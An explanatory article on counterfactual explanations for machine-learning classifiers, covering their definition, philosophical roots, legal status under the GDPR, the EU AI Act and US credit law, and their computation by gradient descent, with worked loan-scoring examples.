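# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers: how they are computed, what they are for, and why they can be unrealistic

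## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation states how the data about a case would have had to differ for a computer model to give a specified different output. In the standard example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, and the bank tells her that it refused the loan because her annual income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such statements to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable, quickly took up the idea. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) listed more than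 fifty technical papers on computing such explanations, or advice based on them.

### A loan decision in numbers

The bank's model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "lend" and "refuse". It receives each case as a list of features, which are recorded facts such as income, age or number of open loans. Most classifiers compute a score, a number for how likely the case is to belong to a class, and compare it with a threshold to choose the class.

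Suppose a very simple lender looks at two features only, income in thousands of pounds and the number of loans the applicant already has, and computes

score = 0.25 + 0.01 × income − 0.1 × open loans

with approval at 0.5 or above. An applicant with £30,000 and two open loans scores 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.35 and gets a refusal. At £45,000 her score is exactly 0.5, and the answer flips.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier's decision flips. For this lender it is a straight line, because an applicant needs £25,000 plus £10,000 for every open loan. For a neural network with many features, it is a complicated surface that nobody can draw. The gradient of the score has one number for each feature, which gives how fast the score changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay the same. For this lender the gradient is 0.01 per thousand pounds and −0.1 per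 loan at every point, but in a neural network it varies from point to point. Wachter and colleagues found their counterfactuals by following the gradient, which is one way to reach the boundary.

Other changes would also take the applicant across the decision boundary. If she had no open loans and her income stayed the same, her score would be 0.55. If she had one open loan and an income of £35,000, it would be 0.5.

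### The definition

Wachter and colleagues give this general form: the classifier returned score p because variables V had the values v1, v2 and so on; if V had instead had the values v1', v2' and so on, with all other variables unchanged, the classifier would have returned score p'. V is the set of features the explanation mentions. The whole original input is x, and the altered input, called the counterfactual, is x'.

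In their view, an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. But they did not think the smallest change was always the most useful, since it may involve something the person cannot change. Partly for that reason, they preferred to offer a varied set of explanations.

The clause about all other variables limits the statement to one case. The simple lender would still refuse somebody with £45,000 and three open loans, whose score is 0.4. The explanation may also leave out a feature that mattered a good deal. The two loans took 0.2 off the score but do not appear in the sentence about £45,000. Wachter and colleagues similarly observe that if the counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

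Other definitions are possible. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) start from nine formal properties one might want a method to have, prove that certain combinations are impossible, and derive five distinct types of counterfactual from the rest. Their running example is a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend. It returns the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if she likes climbing or on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. For a friend who likes reading, it returns the cinema on a freezing day. A counterfactual explanation of the usual sort is "if she had liked skiing, it would have been the mountain." This supplies a new value that is enough to change this one outcome, but it would not change the outcome on a mild day, when a skier also gets the cinema.

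An explanation can also identify a part of the actual case that cannot be replaced by any alternative without changing the outcome. Hot weather is such a part when the output is the beach, since neither mild nor freezing weather gives the same result. The reader's case on the freezing day has no such part, because the output is still the cinema if climbing replaces reading or if mild weather replaces freezing. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods belong to the family that supplies new values for an individual case, and that these methods differ mainly in how they define closeness.

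### The closest possible world

Closeness came into the definition from philosophy. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 used it to explain when a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On their analysis, the sentence is true when C holds in the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a glass that nobody dropped. To judge what would have happened if it had dropped, we think of worlds like ours except for the drop and ignore those in which bubble wrap materialises around the glass or a wizard has made it indestructible.

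Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity, which has been the contested part of his theory ever since. Kit Fine raised the best-known objection in 1975. If President Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles, there would plausibly have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so simply judging overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the respects of similarity, so that large breaches of natural law count most against a world's closeness and approximate likeness in particular facts counts for little or nothing. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, is among the philosophers who have found counterexamples to this ranking too, and frames the problem as how much weight each respect of similarity should carry.

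Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea without settling the dispute. For a classifier, a world is one row of feature values, and closeness is measured by a distance function, d(x, x'), which defines the size of a change to the input. The question of weights becomes more practical, since someone has to decide how a year of age compares with a thousand pounds of income. Wachter and colleagues treated the right choice as dependent on the case.

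### A claim about the model, not the world

Wachter and colleagues meant the sentence about £45,000 as a narrower claim than the statement of cause and effect it sounds like. They drew on the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person S knows p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to "if q were false, S would not believe p", and count q as an explanation of S's belief even if it is not a good reason for it. In their example, someone thinks a person trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" may be true, and it explains his belief, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

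When the classifier takes the believer's place, the loan sentence means that the classifier's output depends on the income entry. This dependence is causal in a limited sense, because a program's inputs determine its output. The explanation gives no evidence about whether a higher income makes people more likely to repay.

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares counterfactual explanations with causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies. A medical researcher fixes the "if" (the patient takes the drug) and wants to know the "then". Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the researcher relies on averages over groups and on assumptions that the data cannot test. A counterfactual explanation starts from the "then" (the applicant gets the loan) and looks for an "if" that would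 produce it for that one applicant. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the model on the altered input. This shows only how the model behaves, because the model relies on correlations in its training data, and these need not match causes in the world.

A counterfactual explanation is not yet advice, because it holds all other variables constant, and in real life changing one variable can change others. Someone who moves to a better-paid job, for example, also starts again at zero years with her employer. Karimi and colleagues distinguish between asking what profile would have led to the loan and asking what actions would have produced that profile. Answering the first question requires knowing only how the model's prediction depends on its inputs, while answering the second also requires knowing how the inputs causally affect one another, which is much harder to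 find out.

Counterfactual explanations may appeal to people partly because they can be read as causal claims about the world, not just facts about a program. A rejected applicant who reads "if your income had been £45,000" will probably read it this way. Lewis wanted his theory of counterfactuals to capture causal dependence, and Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, attributes the explanatory force of counterfactual explanations mainly to their connection with causality.

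### Earlier and rival explanations

Explanations similar to counterfactuals are older than current machine learning. Expert systems, the rule-based programs of early AI, could justify a conclusion by citing the rule behind it. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infectious disease, had a rule that a gram-negative, coccus-shaped organism was, on strongly suggestive evidence, Neisseria. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is close to a counterfactual, because with a different stain or shape the program would not have been confident of Neisseria. The two are not equivalent, since some samples that fail the rule could still get the same diagnosis. Such explanations also covered only the rule's own conditions. Humans determined the organism's shape outside the program, whereas a counterfactual works just as well on a model that goes all the way from raw data to diagnosis.

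For trained models, which have no hand-written rules to cite, "explanation" came to mean an account of the internal logic or a simplified approximation of it. The problem with describing the internal logic is its size. Even the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades has 941 weights, and leading networks of the time had more than ten million parameters. A counterfactual explanation describes only how the model's decision depends on facts outside the model. This makes it short but unsuitable for some purposes. Wachter and colleagues concede that it may be insufficient when someone needs to understand how a system functions, and that it does not provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is fair.

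Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of approximation, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of an input, each with some of its parts missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The user sees a short list of features with weights. If a model predicts flu, the list might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weighted sum only has to match the classifier near the one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even there, no faithful sum may exist. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that sampling the copies introduces uncertainty into LIME's explanations.

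Such a list does not contain the figure £45,000. Shmueli and colleagues note that LIME, like the similar method SHAP, explains a numerical score and gives no counterfactual for the predicted class. Wachter and colleagues tried to extract one. They fitted straight lines to a wavy curve of a single variable, around the same point but over ranges of different width. Some lines sloped up, some sloped down and some were flat. Then they asked what value of the variable would bring the score down to −10. One line gave −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two flat lines implied that no score other than 0 was possible, and a fourth gave a value near 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The counterfactual method gave 2.15, which is correct. The curve is artificial and suits their argument, and they grant that the two methods are generally incomparable, since a counterfactual does not help someone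 who wants to know how the score behaves close by.

Martens and Provost had earlier looked for changes that flip a classifier's decision. Their first paper on the subject, *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011), dealt with models that classify text. Their later journal article, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes a document's class, meaning that removing only some of them does not change it. Their main case was a classifier that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. For one page with adult content, the explanation was six words, including "welcome", which looked odd until they realised that many adult sites open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. Martens and Provost rejected lists of word weights for this task because, with thousands of words, a list does not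 show which combination led to the decision.

Shmueli and colleagues, who include Martens, credit this work as the first counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues call it the most closely related work in machine learning, but note that its method could only remove words. It could not easily be extended to add words or to change continuous quantities such as income.

### Inputs that no real case resembles

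A method that can set features to any value can produce inputs that describe nothing real. If we plot adults by height and shoe size, the points form a slanting band. No points lie where a two-metre-tall adult would have a toddler's shoe size, although anyone could enter those numbers into a form. The band is a simple example of a data manifold, the small part of the input space where real cases lie. A counterfactual can receive the wanted prediction and still be off-manifold, meaning outside this region. The loan example could have this problem if nobody in the applicant's line of work earns £45,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing income and career together so that the result is a realistic possible world.

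An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. Freiesleben gives the example of a 3-D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. A search for the nearest input with a different output can return an adversarial example instead of an informative counterfactual.

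## Deciding what the explanation must do

Wachter and colleagues chose their three aims (to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later) from the standpoint of the data subject, the legal term for a person whose data an organisation collects and evaluates. They did not present this list as complete. Most earlier explanation methods mainly served programmers debugging a model, whereas these aims required an explanation to help someone outside the organisation act.

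### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues mainly argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. They thought it unclear whether anyone could ever explain the logic behind a particular decision in a way people could understand, because the leading neural networks are so large and human working memory holds about seven items. A law that required such an explanation might therefore prohibit many standard models. A person given a counterfactual, however, only has to compare her data with an altered version of it.

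The recipient also has little to take in, because a good counterfactual changes only one or two facts. Wachter and colleagues did not test with recipients whether this helps, and user studies came later.

A company can issue counterfactuals without publishing its formula or anybody else's data, so concern for trade secrets gives it less reason to object. As the paper acknowledges, this holds only while the number of counterfactuals stays small. The simple lender that scores income and open loans could reveal its whole approval rule in two counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would be just enough with two open loans, and £35,000 with one. If she guesses that the decision boundary is a straight line, she can draw it through these two points and work out the income that any other applicant needs. Reconstructing a model with hundreds of features would take far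 more counterfactuals. But the paper also recommends giving each person a varied set of them, which makes the rule harder to keep secret.

Counterfactuals are also easy to compute. The optimisers that train neural networks can find them, so a company could automatically attach one to every decision. Individuals or independent auditors could instead request them through an online interface, though Wachter and colleagues left open who would pay for it. Either way, the counterfactual has to come from the version of the model that made the decision. Companies retrain and replace their models, so they would need to compute the counterfactual immediately or archive a copy of the model.

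The paper therefore proposed that companies give counterfactuals to anyone who requests them, whether the decision was favourable or unfavourable, and whether or not a human took part in making it.

### Understanding a decision

Suppose the simple lender also subtracts 0.05 from the score of anyone born abroad. An applicant born abroad has an income of £42,000 and, according to her file, two open loans. Her score is 0.25 + 0.42 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.42, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the lender refuses her application and tells her, "If your income had been £50,000, you would have been offered the loan."

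The sentence is true, and she learns from it that income counted, but not that an otherwise identical applicant born in the country would have needed only £45,000. Changing her birthplace alone would raise her score to 0.47, which is still a refusal, so no explanation that changes a single feature can reveal the penalty for being born abroad. An explanation that changes two features, such as "if you had been born here and your income had been £45,000", would reveal it, but a search that favours changing as few features as possible would pass over that explanation.

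This is why Wachter and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged. One that changes race does show that race affected the score. Changing race adds to the distance, so if it had made no difference to the score, the search could have found a closer counterfactual without changing it. Their counterfactuals for law students changed the race of black students but not of white ones, although the same model scored both groups.

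Research on fairness often reverses the question. Kusner and colleagues, whose work the 2017 paper discusses, imagine the same person with a different race or sex and require the decision to stay the same. If we only swapped the entry for birthplace, even this test would not reveal the birthplace penalty for the applicant who earns £42,000, because she is refused either way. Among applicants with two open loans, the penalty changes the decision only for those who earn at least £45,000 and less than £50,000. To find it, an investigator would have to compare scores instead of decisions, or look at many applicants.

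Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions can. They cite Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, who found that a model restricted mainly to features people considered fair was less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

Giving the applicant several counterfactuals would help her understand more of the decision. If she were also told that she would have been approved with one open loan instead of two, she would know that her loans had counted. But each extra counterfactual gives her more to absorb and reveals more of the lender's rule, so keeping the explanation short and the rule secret means telling her less.

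### Contesting a decision

The clearest ground for contesting a decision is that it relied on wrong data. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and EU law lets her correct inaccurate ones but does not require the company to tell her which items influenced a decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that without knowing this, she would have to check everything. A counterfactual narrows the search. If it mentions income, she can start by comparing the recorded income with her payslips.

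The entry that a counterfactual changes may not be the one that is wrong. Suppose the applicant with an income of £42,000 paid off one of her two loans last year, but the lender's file is out of date. With the correct entry, she would score 0.52 and get the loan. The counterfactual "if your income had been £50,000" would lead her to check her income, which is recorded correctly, and she may conclude that the refusal was sound. She needs the counterfactual "if you had had one open loan", but whether the lender's search produces it depends on how the search weighs a loan against £8,000 of income.

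The search ignores how changing one feature would affect others in real life. The best defence of this apparent defect is that an error in a file often changes one feature without affecting the others. A clerk who mistypes an income, for example, does not alter the person's age or job. Wachter and colleagues give this as one reason for not using a causal model, along with the difficulty of building an accurate one and explaining it to laypeople.

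A counterfactual can also provide evidence that the model used a protected attribute, such as race or sex. This may be a reason to complain, but it does not prove illegal discrimination, because the law sometimes lets an organisation use such an attribute if it can justify doing so.

If the data is correct and no protected attribute appears, a counterfactual gives the applicant little basis for a challenge. She knows that an income of £50,000 would have been enough, but not whether higher earners repay more often or whether the lender checked. Wachter and colleagues list problematic inferences and flaws in the algorithm's reasoning among the possible grounds for a challenge, but their own example concerns inaccurate or incomplete financial data. They grant that knowing why the system treats income as relevant may be desirable, but do not consider it necessary for contesting a decision based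 on income. That seems right if the applicant disputes the income figure, but if she accepts the figure and objects to the rule, she would need evidence about how well the rule predicts repayment, which a counterfactual cannot provide.

The value of the explanation also depends on how the company reconsiders its decision. If a human reviewer starts afresh and ignores the model, the reasons for the model's output hardly matter. But if the reviewer weighs the model's assessment against the applicant's objections, or corrects the data and runs the model again, the applicant benefits from knowing what to object to. The same is true if the second decision is fully automated.

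### Changing a future decision

Many unfavourable decisions rest on accurate data and would stand if challenged. The applicant may prefer to change her situation and apply again, and a counterfactual gives her a figure to aim for. If she expects a pay rise to £46,000, she can see that the rise alone will not be enough.

The figure is useful only if the lender still applies the same rule when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues limit their claim to models that change little over time or that a company keeps using for the individual's next application. They also suggest that a company could promise by contract to give the preferred outcome to anyone who meets the counterfactual's terms within a set period. Without such a promise, she may spend two years raising her income to £50,000 and find that the lender now requires £55,000.

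If the explanation is meant as advice, the change it suggests must also be possible, and must not affect anything else the model uses. Treating features as independent works for a clerk's typing error, but not for a move to a better-paid job, which also resets the applicant's years with an employer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies may undermine counterfactuals as guides to future behaviour, but respond that the explanation still identifies data that influenced the past decision. They are right, though this only supports using the explanation to understand the decision, not as advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan later made the gap between changing a feature and taking an action in real life central to their critique.

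### Different counterfactuals for the same applicant

The best counterfactual for the applicant born abroad therefore depends on why she wants it. To understand the rule, she would want counterfactuals that change her birthplace as well as her income, because only these reveal the penalty. To contest the refusal, she would want the lender to look for entries that are likely to be wrong and would change the result if corrected, such as the loan she has already repaid. For advice, the search should keep her birthplace fixed and look for changes she can make, such as earning £8,000 more or, if the file were correct, paying off a loan.

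A search for errors in a person's data and a search for advice need different rules. A search for errors must be able to change the person's birthplace, because a clerk may well have entered it wrongly, but a search for advice should leave it fixed, because the person can't change it. The distance function should differ too. In a search for errors, a small distance should mean a mistake that happens easily, and in a search for advice it should mean a change that takes little time or effort. Adding a zero to an income figure should therefore be a small distance in a search for errors, because it is an easy mistake to make, but a large one in a search for advice, because earning ten times as much is hard.

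Wachter and colleagues left it to future research to work out which distance and which set of counterfactuals suit a particular case. Their examples use a general-purpose distance, and they argue that the resulting counterfactuals serve all three aims. A company that automatically sends everyone the nearest counterfactual has in effect decided what the explanation is for without asking the recipient.

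### What the GDPR seemed to require in 2017

The legal argument in the 2017 paper concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by national or EU law, and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

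The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which lists an explanation of the decision as one of the suitable safeguards. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help to interpret a law but are not binding on their own. The binding Articles 13, 14 and 15 instead require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues read this as a general overview of the system, not the reasons for one person's result. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company must provide the information before automated decision-making begins, when there is no individual result to explain. Article 15 lets people ask at any time, including after a decision, but Wachter and colleagues gave it the same meaning because it uses the same words. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory group of data-protection authorities at the time, supported this reading.

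They also found no link in the text between the right to contest a decision and any right to an explanation of it. Even the existing safeguards were narrow, because if a human takes over after a challenge, the new decision is no longer solely automated and the safeguards of Article 22 do not apply to it. They concluded that the GDPR offered little support for any of their three aims, and argued that companies should offer counterfactuals voluntarily.

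### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected part of this reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, that score indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

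The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more. The company went to court and claimed a trade secret, but lost in 2019. It still provided nothing new, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company owed her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted, as a check, a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU judges whether the GDPR required this much.

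The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The judges reasoned from the law's purpose that the information under Article 15 must enable people to make full use of their right to contest a decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues had not found this link between the two rights in the text, and the judges used Recital 71 to support it.

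The judgment is close to the 2017 paper, however, on the form of the explanation. The judges wrote that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use the term.

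The cautious wording allows the Vienna court to accept such information but does not oblige any company to provide it. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says slightly more strongly that such information "could in particular be appropriate", but the release is unofficial and does not bind the judges.

One counterfactual would probably also not be enough. The Court of Justice requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. A sentence about £50,000 identifies one such item and omits the loans and the birthplace. A company that computed its counterfactual on a newer model, or on a simplified copy, would not be describing what it had actually applied. In CK's case, the judges expected an explanation of why the score she had received differed from the result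 of the actual assessment.

Another part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data so that they can check it for errors, and the judges held that the explanation does not also have to serve this purpose. For the applicant whose repaid loan is still on file, this access may be more useful than the explanation, because she could find the error even if it did not appear in a counterfactual.

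A company can also no longer refuse access to information simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. Companies still have some commercial reason to use counterfactuals, because a company that can satisfy a customer with a few of them may never have to show anyone its formula.

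### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a further right to an explanation (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

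Article 86 covers some cases that the GDPR right does not, because the decision need not be solely automated. For example, it can cover a bank employee's refusal of a loan based on a system's output. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, infers that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR explanation is available. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the practical impact will be limited, both because of this restriction and because the right covers only high-risk systems.

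On the face of the text, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, though a recent amendment makes this less certain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that start date, which is when the AI Act began to apply in general. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that the amendment kept the general date but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

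But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027 and that nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. The amended Act does not settle this. It also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. Read literally, the exemption also covers the duty to explain, so a bank could keep an old scoring system outside Article 86 for years.

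The article also does not specify what form an explanation must take. BEUC wants official guidelines under which explanations would let people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as ineffective human oversight, biased data or inadequate validation. A counterfactual could not do this, because it shows only how the output depends on the entries in one person's file.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

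American law has long required lenders to explain why they refuse credit, whether a human or a model makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that turns down an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally up to four.

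These notices need not contain counterfactuals. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. A notice to the applicant with £42,000 might list only her income and her existing loans. That would give her no figure to aim for, but it would direct her to the loans, where the error is.

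## Computing the counterfactual with gradients

The £50,000 in "if your income had been £50,000" comes from a search for an altered input that gets a different decision. If a lender's model uses two features and has a straight decision boundary, anyone can do this search on paper. For neural networks, Wachter and colleagues ran this search with the same procedure that trains the network.

### From adjusting the weights to adjusting the input

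A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a score. Training keeps the data fixed and looks for the weights w that minimise

error(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

over the training cases. Here f(xᵢ) is the score of case i, yᵢ is the correct answer for that case, and ρ(w) is a penalty that usually keeps the weights small. The computer works out how the total would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many times. This procedure is gradient descent.

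To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. The software that calculates gradients for the weights can also calculate them for the features. A target score y' replaces the correct answer, and the distance from the original input replaces the penalty on the weights. The full objective is

min over x', max over λ, of λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The first term is the squared difference between the counterfactual's score and the target, multiplied by a nonnegative number λ (lambda). The second term is the distance between the counterfactual and the original input.

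The maximum over λ works as a constraint that x' must hit the target exactly. If x' misses the target, even slightly, increasing λ raises the total without limit, so that x' cannot be the minimum. If x' hits the target, the first term is zero for every λ and only the distance remains. Minimising over x' therefore selects the input closest to x among those that hit the target.

A computer cannot work with an infinite λ, so in practice the search raises λ in stages:

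1. Choose a target, a small λ and a starting point for x'.
2. Keep λ fixed and lower the total by gradient descent. Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a common version that sets a separate step size for each feature based on its recent gradients.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and repeat step 2.
4. When the score is close enough, record x' and start again from another random point.
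5. Return the best x' found, and keep the others as alternative explanations.

The method leaves the details of this schedule open. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, started with λ = 1, ran 1,000 steps of descent, and doubled λ whenever the result still received the unfavourable decision. Wachter and colleagues had found the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant, because any optimiser that could train the classifier seemed to work equally well. But in Slack and colleagues' experiments, Adam sometimes got stuck at the starting point, and they had to switch to gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

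### A loan model worked by hand

Suppose a lender looks at income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and computes

f = 0.05 × income + 0.2 × savings − 3

with approval at 0 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000 scores 1.5 + 0.8 − 3 = −0.7, so the lender refuses her. The target is 0. For the distance, we square the change in each feature and add the squares together (the squared Euclidean distance), which treats £1,000 of income and £1,000 of savings as equally large changes. The next section discusses distances that weight the features differently.

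With λ = 100, the search starts at the applicant's own data. The distance is zero there, so only the score term contributes to the gradient, which is 2 × 100 × (−0.7) × (0.05, 0.2) = (−7, −28). With a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent raises income by 0.07 and savings by 0.28. The new point, (30.07, 4.28), scores −0.64. From the second step onwards, the distance term pulls x' back towards the applicant's data, and the steps get smaller. After about forty steps, x' has almost settled at (30.7, 6.7), where the gradients of the two terms cancel.

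Because this score is linear, we can also calculate the resting point directly. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that

λ(f(x') − y')w + (x' − x) = 0

where w = (0.05, 0.2) is the gradient of the score. The change x' − x must therefore be some multiple of w. Solving for that multiple gives

x' − x = λm·w / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

where m = 0.7 is the original gap to the target and ‖w‖² = 0.05² + 0.2² = 0.0425. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive an equivalent formula for any linear score. The remaining gap is m / (1 + λ‖w‖²), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero:

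| λ | Income (£1,000s) | Savings (£1,000s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2 | 5.0 | −0.49 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 6.7 | −0.13 |
| 1,000 | 30.8 | 7.2 | −0.016 |
| limit | 30.8 | 7.3 | 0 |

In the limit, the explanation would be that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £30,800 and her savings £7,300. Savings change four times as much as income because they have four times the weight in the score.

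Starting with a very large λ to save time can make plain gradient descent diverge. With λ = 10,000 and the same step size, the first step lands on an income of £37,000 and savings of £32,000, far beyond the boundary, and the second takes her savings to about minus £179,000. Adam limits the size of its steps, so it would not diverge like this, but with a very large λ the distance has little influence at first, and the search may settle on a distant counterfactual.

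Some later papers multiply the distance, rather than the squared gap, by λ. Pawelczyk and colleagues do this, as does the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024). A large λ then keeps the counterfactual close to the original input, so the search has to lower λ to reach the target. In the loan model, a λ of 0.1 on the distance gives the score of −0.49, and 0.001 gives −0.016. Pawelczyk and colleagues nevertheless describe increasing λ until the score reaches the target, which under their formula would move the counterfactual back towards the applicant's data. Slack and colleagues correctly lower λ when they use DiCE, a program that looks for several different counterfactuals at once and multiplies the distance by λ. They start λ at 10 and divide it by ten until the search succeeds.

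### Aiming slightly past the threshold

With a target of exactly 0, every finite λ in the table gives a counterfactual that the lender would still refuse. Even at λ = 1,000, the score is −0.016, so the explanation would be false, though by a small margin.

A slightly higher target fixes this. With a target of 0.05 and λ = 1,000, the search finds an income of £30,900 and savings of £7,400, which score about 0.03 and get the loan. That is roughly £40 more income and £150 more savings than at the exact boundary. Slack and colleagues set a much higher target, a probability of 1 for the favourable outcome, but accept any result above 0.5.

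A margin also helps an applicant who follows the explanation but doesn't match it exactly. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that requires a pay rise of £5,342.04, which nobody can arrange to the penny. They report that for linear models, a higher score is enough to protect a counterfactual against such small deviations. It may not be enough for a complicated network, where a point with a high score can have neighbours with low ones, so some methods require high scores all around the counterfactual. This extra protection usually moves the counterfactual further from the person's data. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that manages this trade-off and guarantees a minimum level of protection.

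But Jiang and colleagues also cite experiments in which several methods with such protection often found closer counterfactuals than methods without it. Adding a requirement can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer, so in those cases the unprotected methods must have missed nearer ones.

### Local minima and the starting point

The total for a linear score has only one minimum, so the starting point makes no difference. A neural network's score can rise and fall many times across the input space. Gradient descent can then stop at a local minimum, a point from which every small step increases the total, even though the total is lower somewhere further away.

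Suppose a network also considers the size of the loan. For one applicant, it approves requests of up to £7,000, and also requests of £15,000 or more, because borrowers usually secure large loans on a house. The score dips between these amounts and is lowest at £9,000. If she asks for £10,000, a slightly larger loan raises her score, so a search that starts from her data goes up to £15,000, even though £7,000 is closer. A small change in the starting amount can also change the result abruptly, since a search from £9,100 ends at £15,000, while one from £8,900 ends at £7,000.

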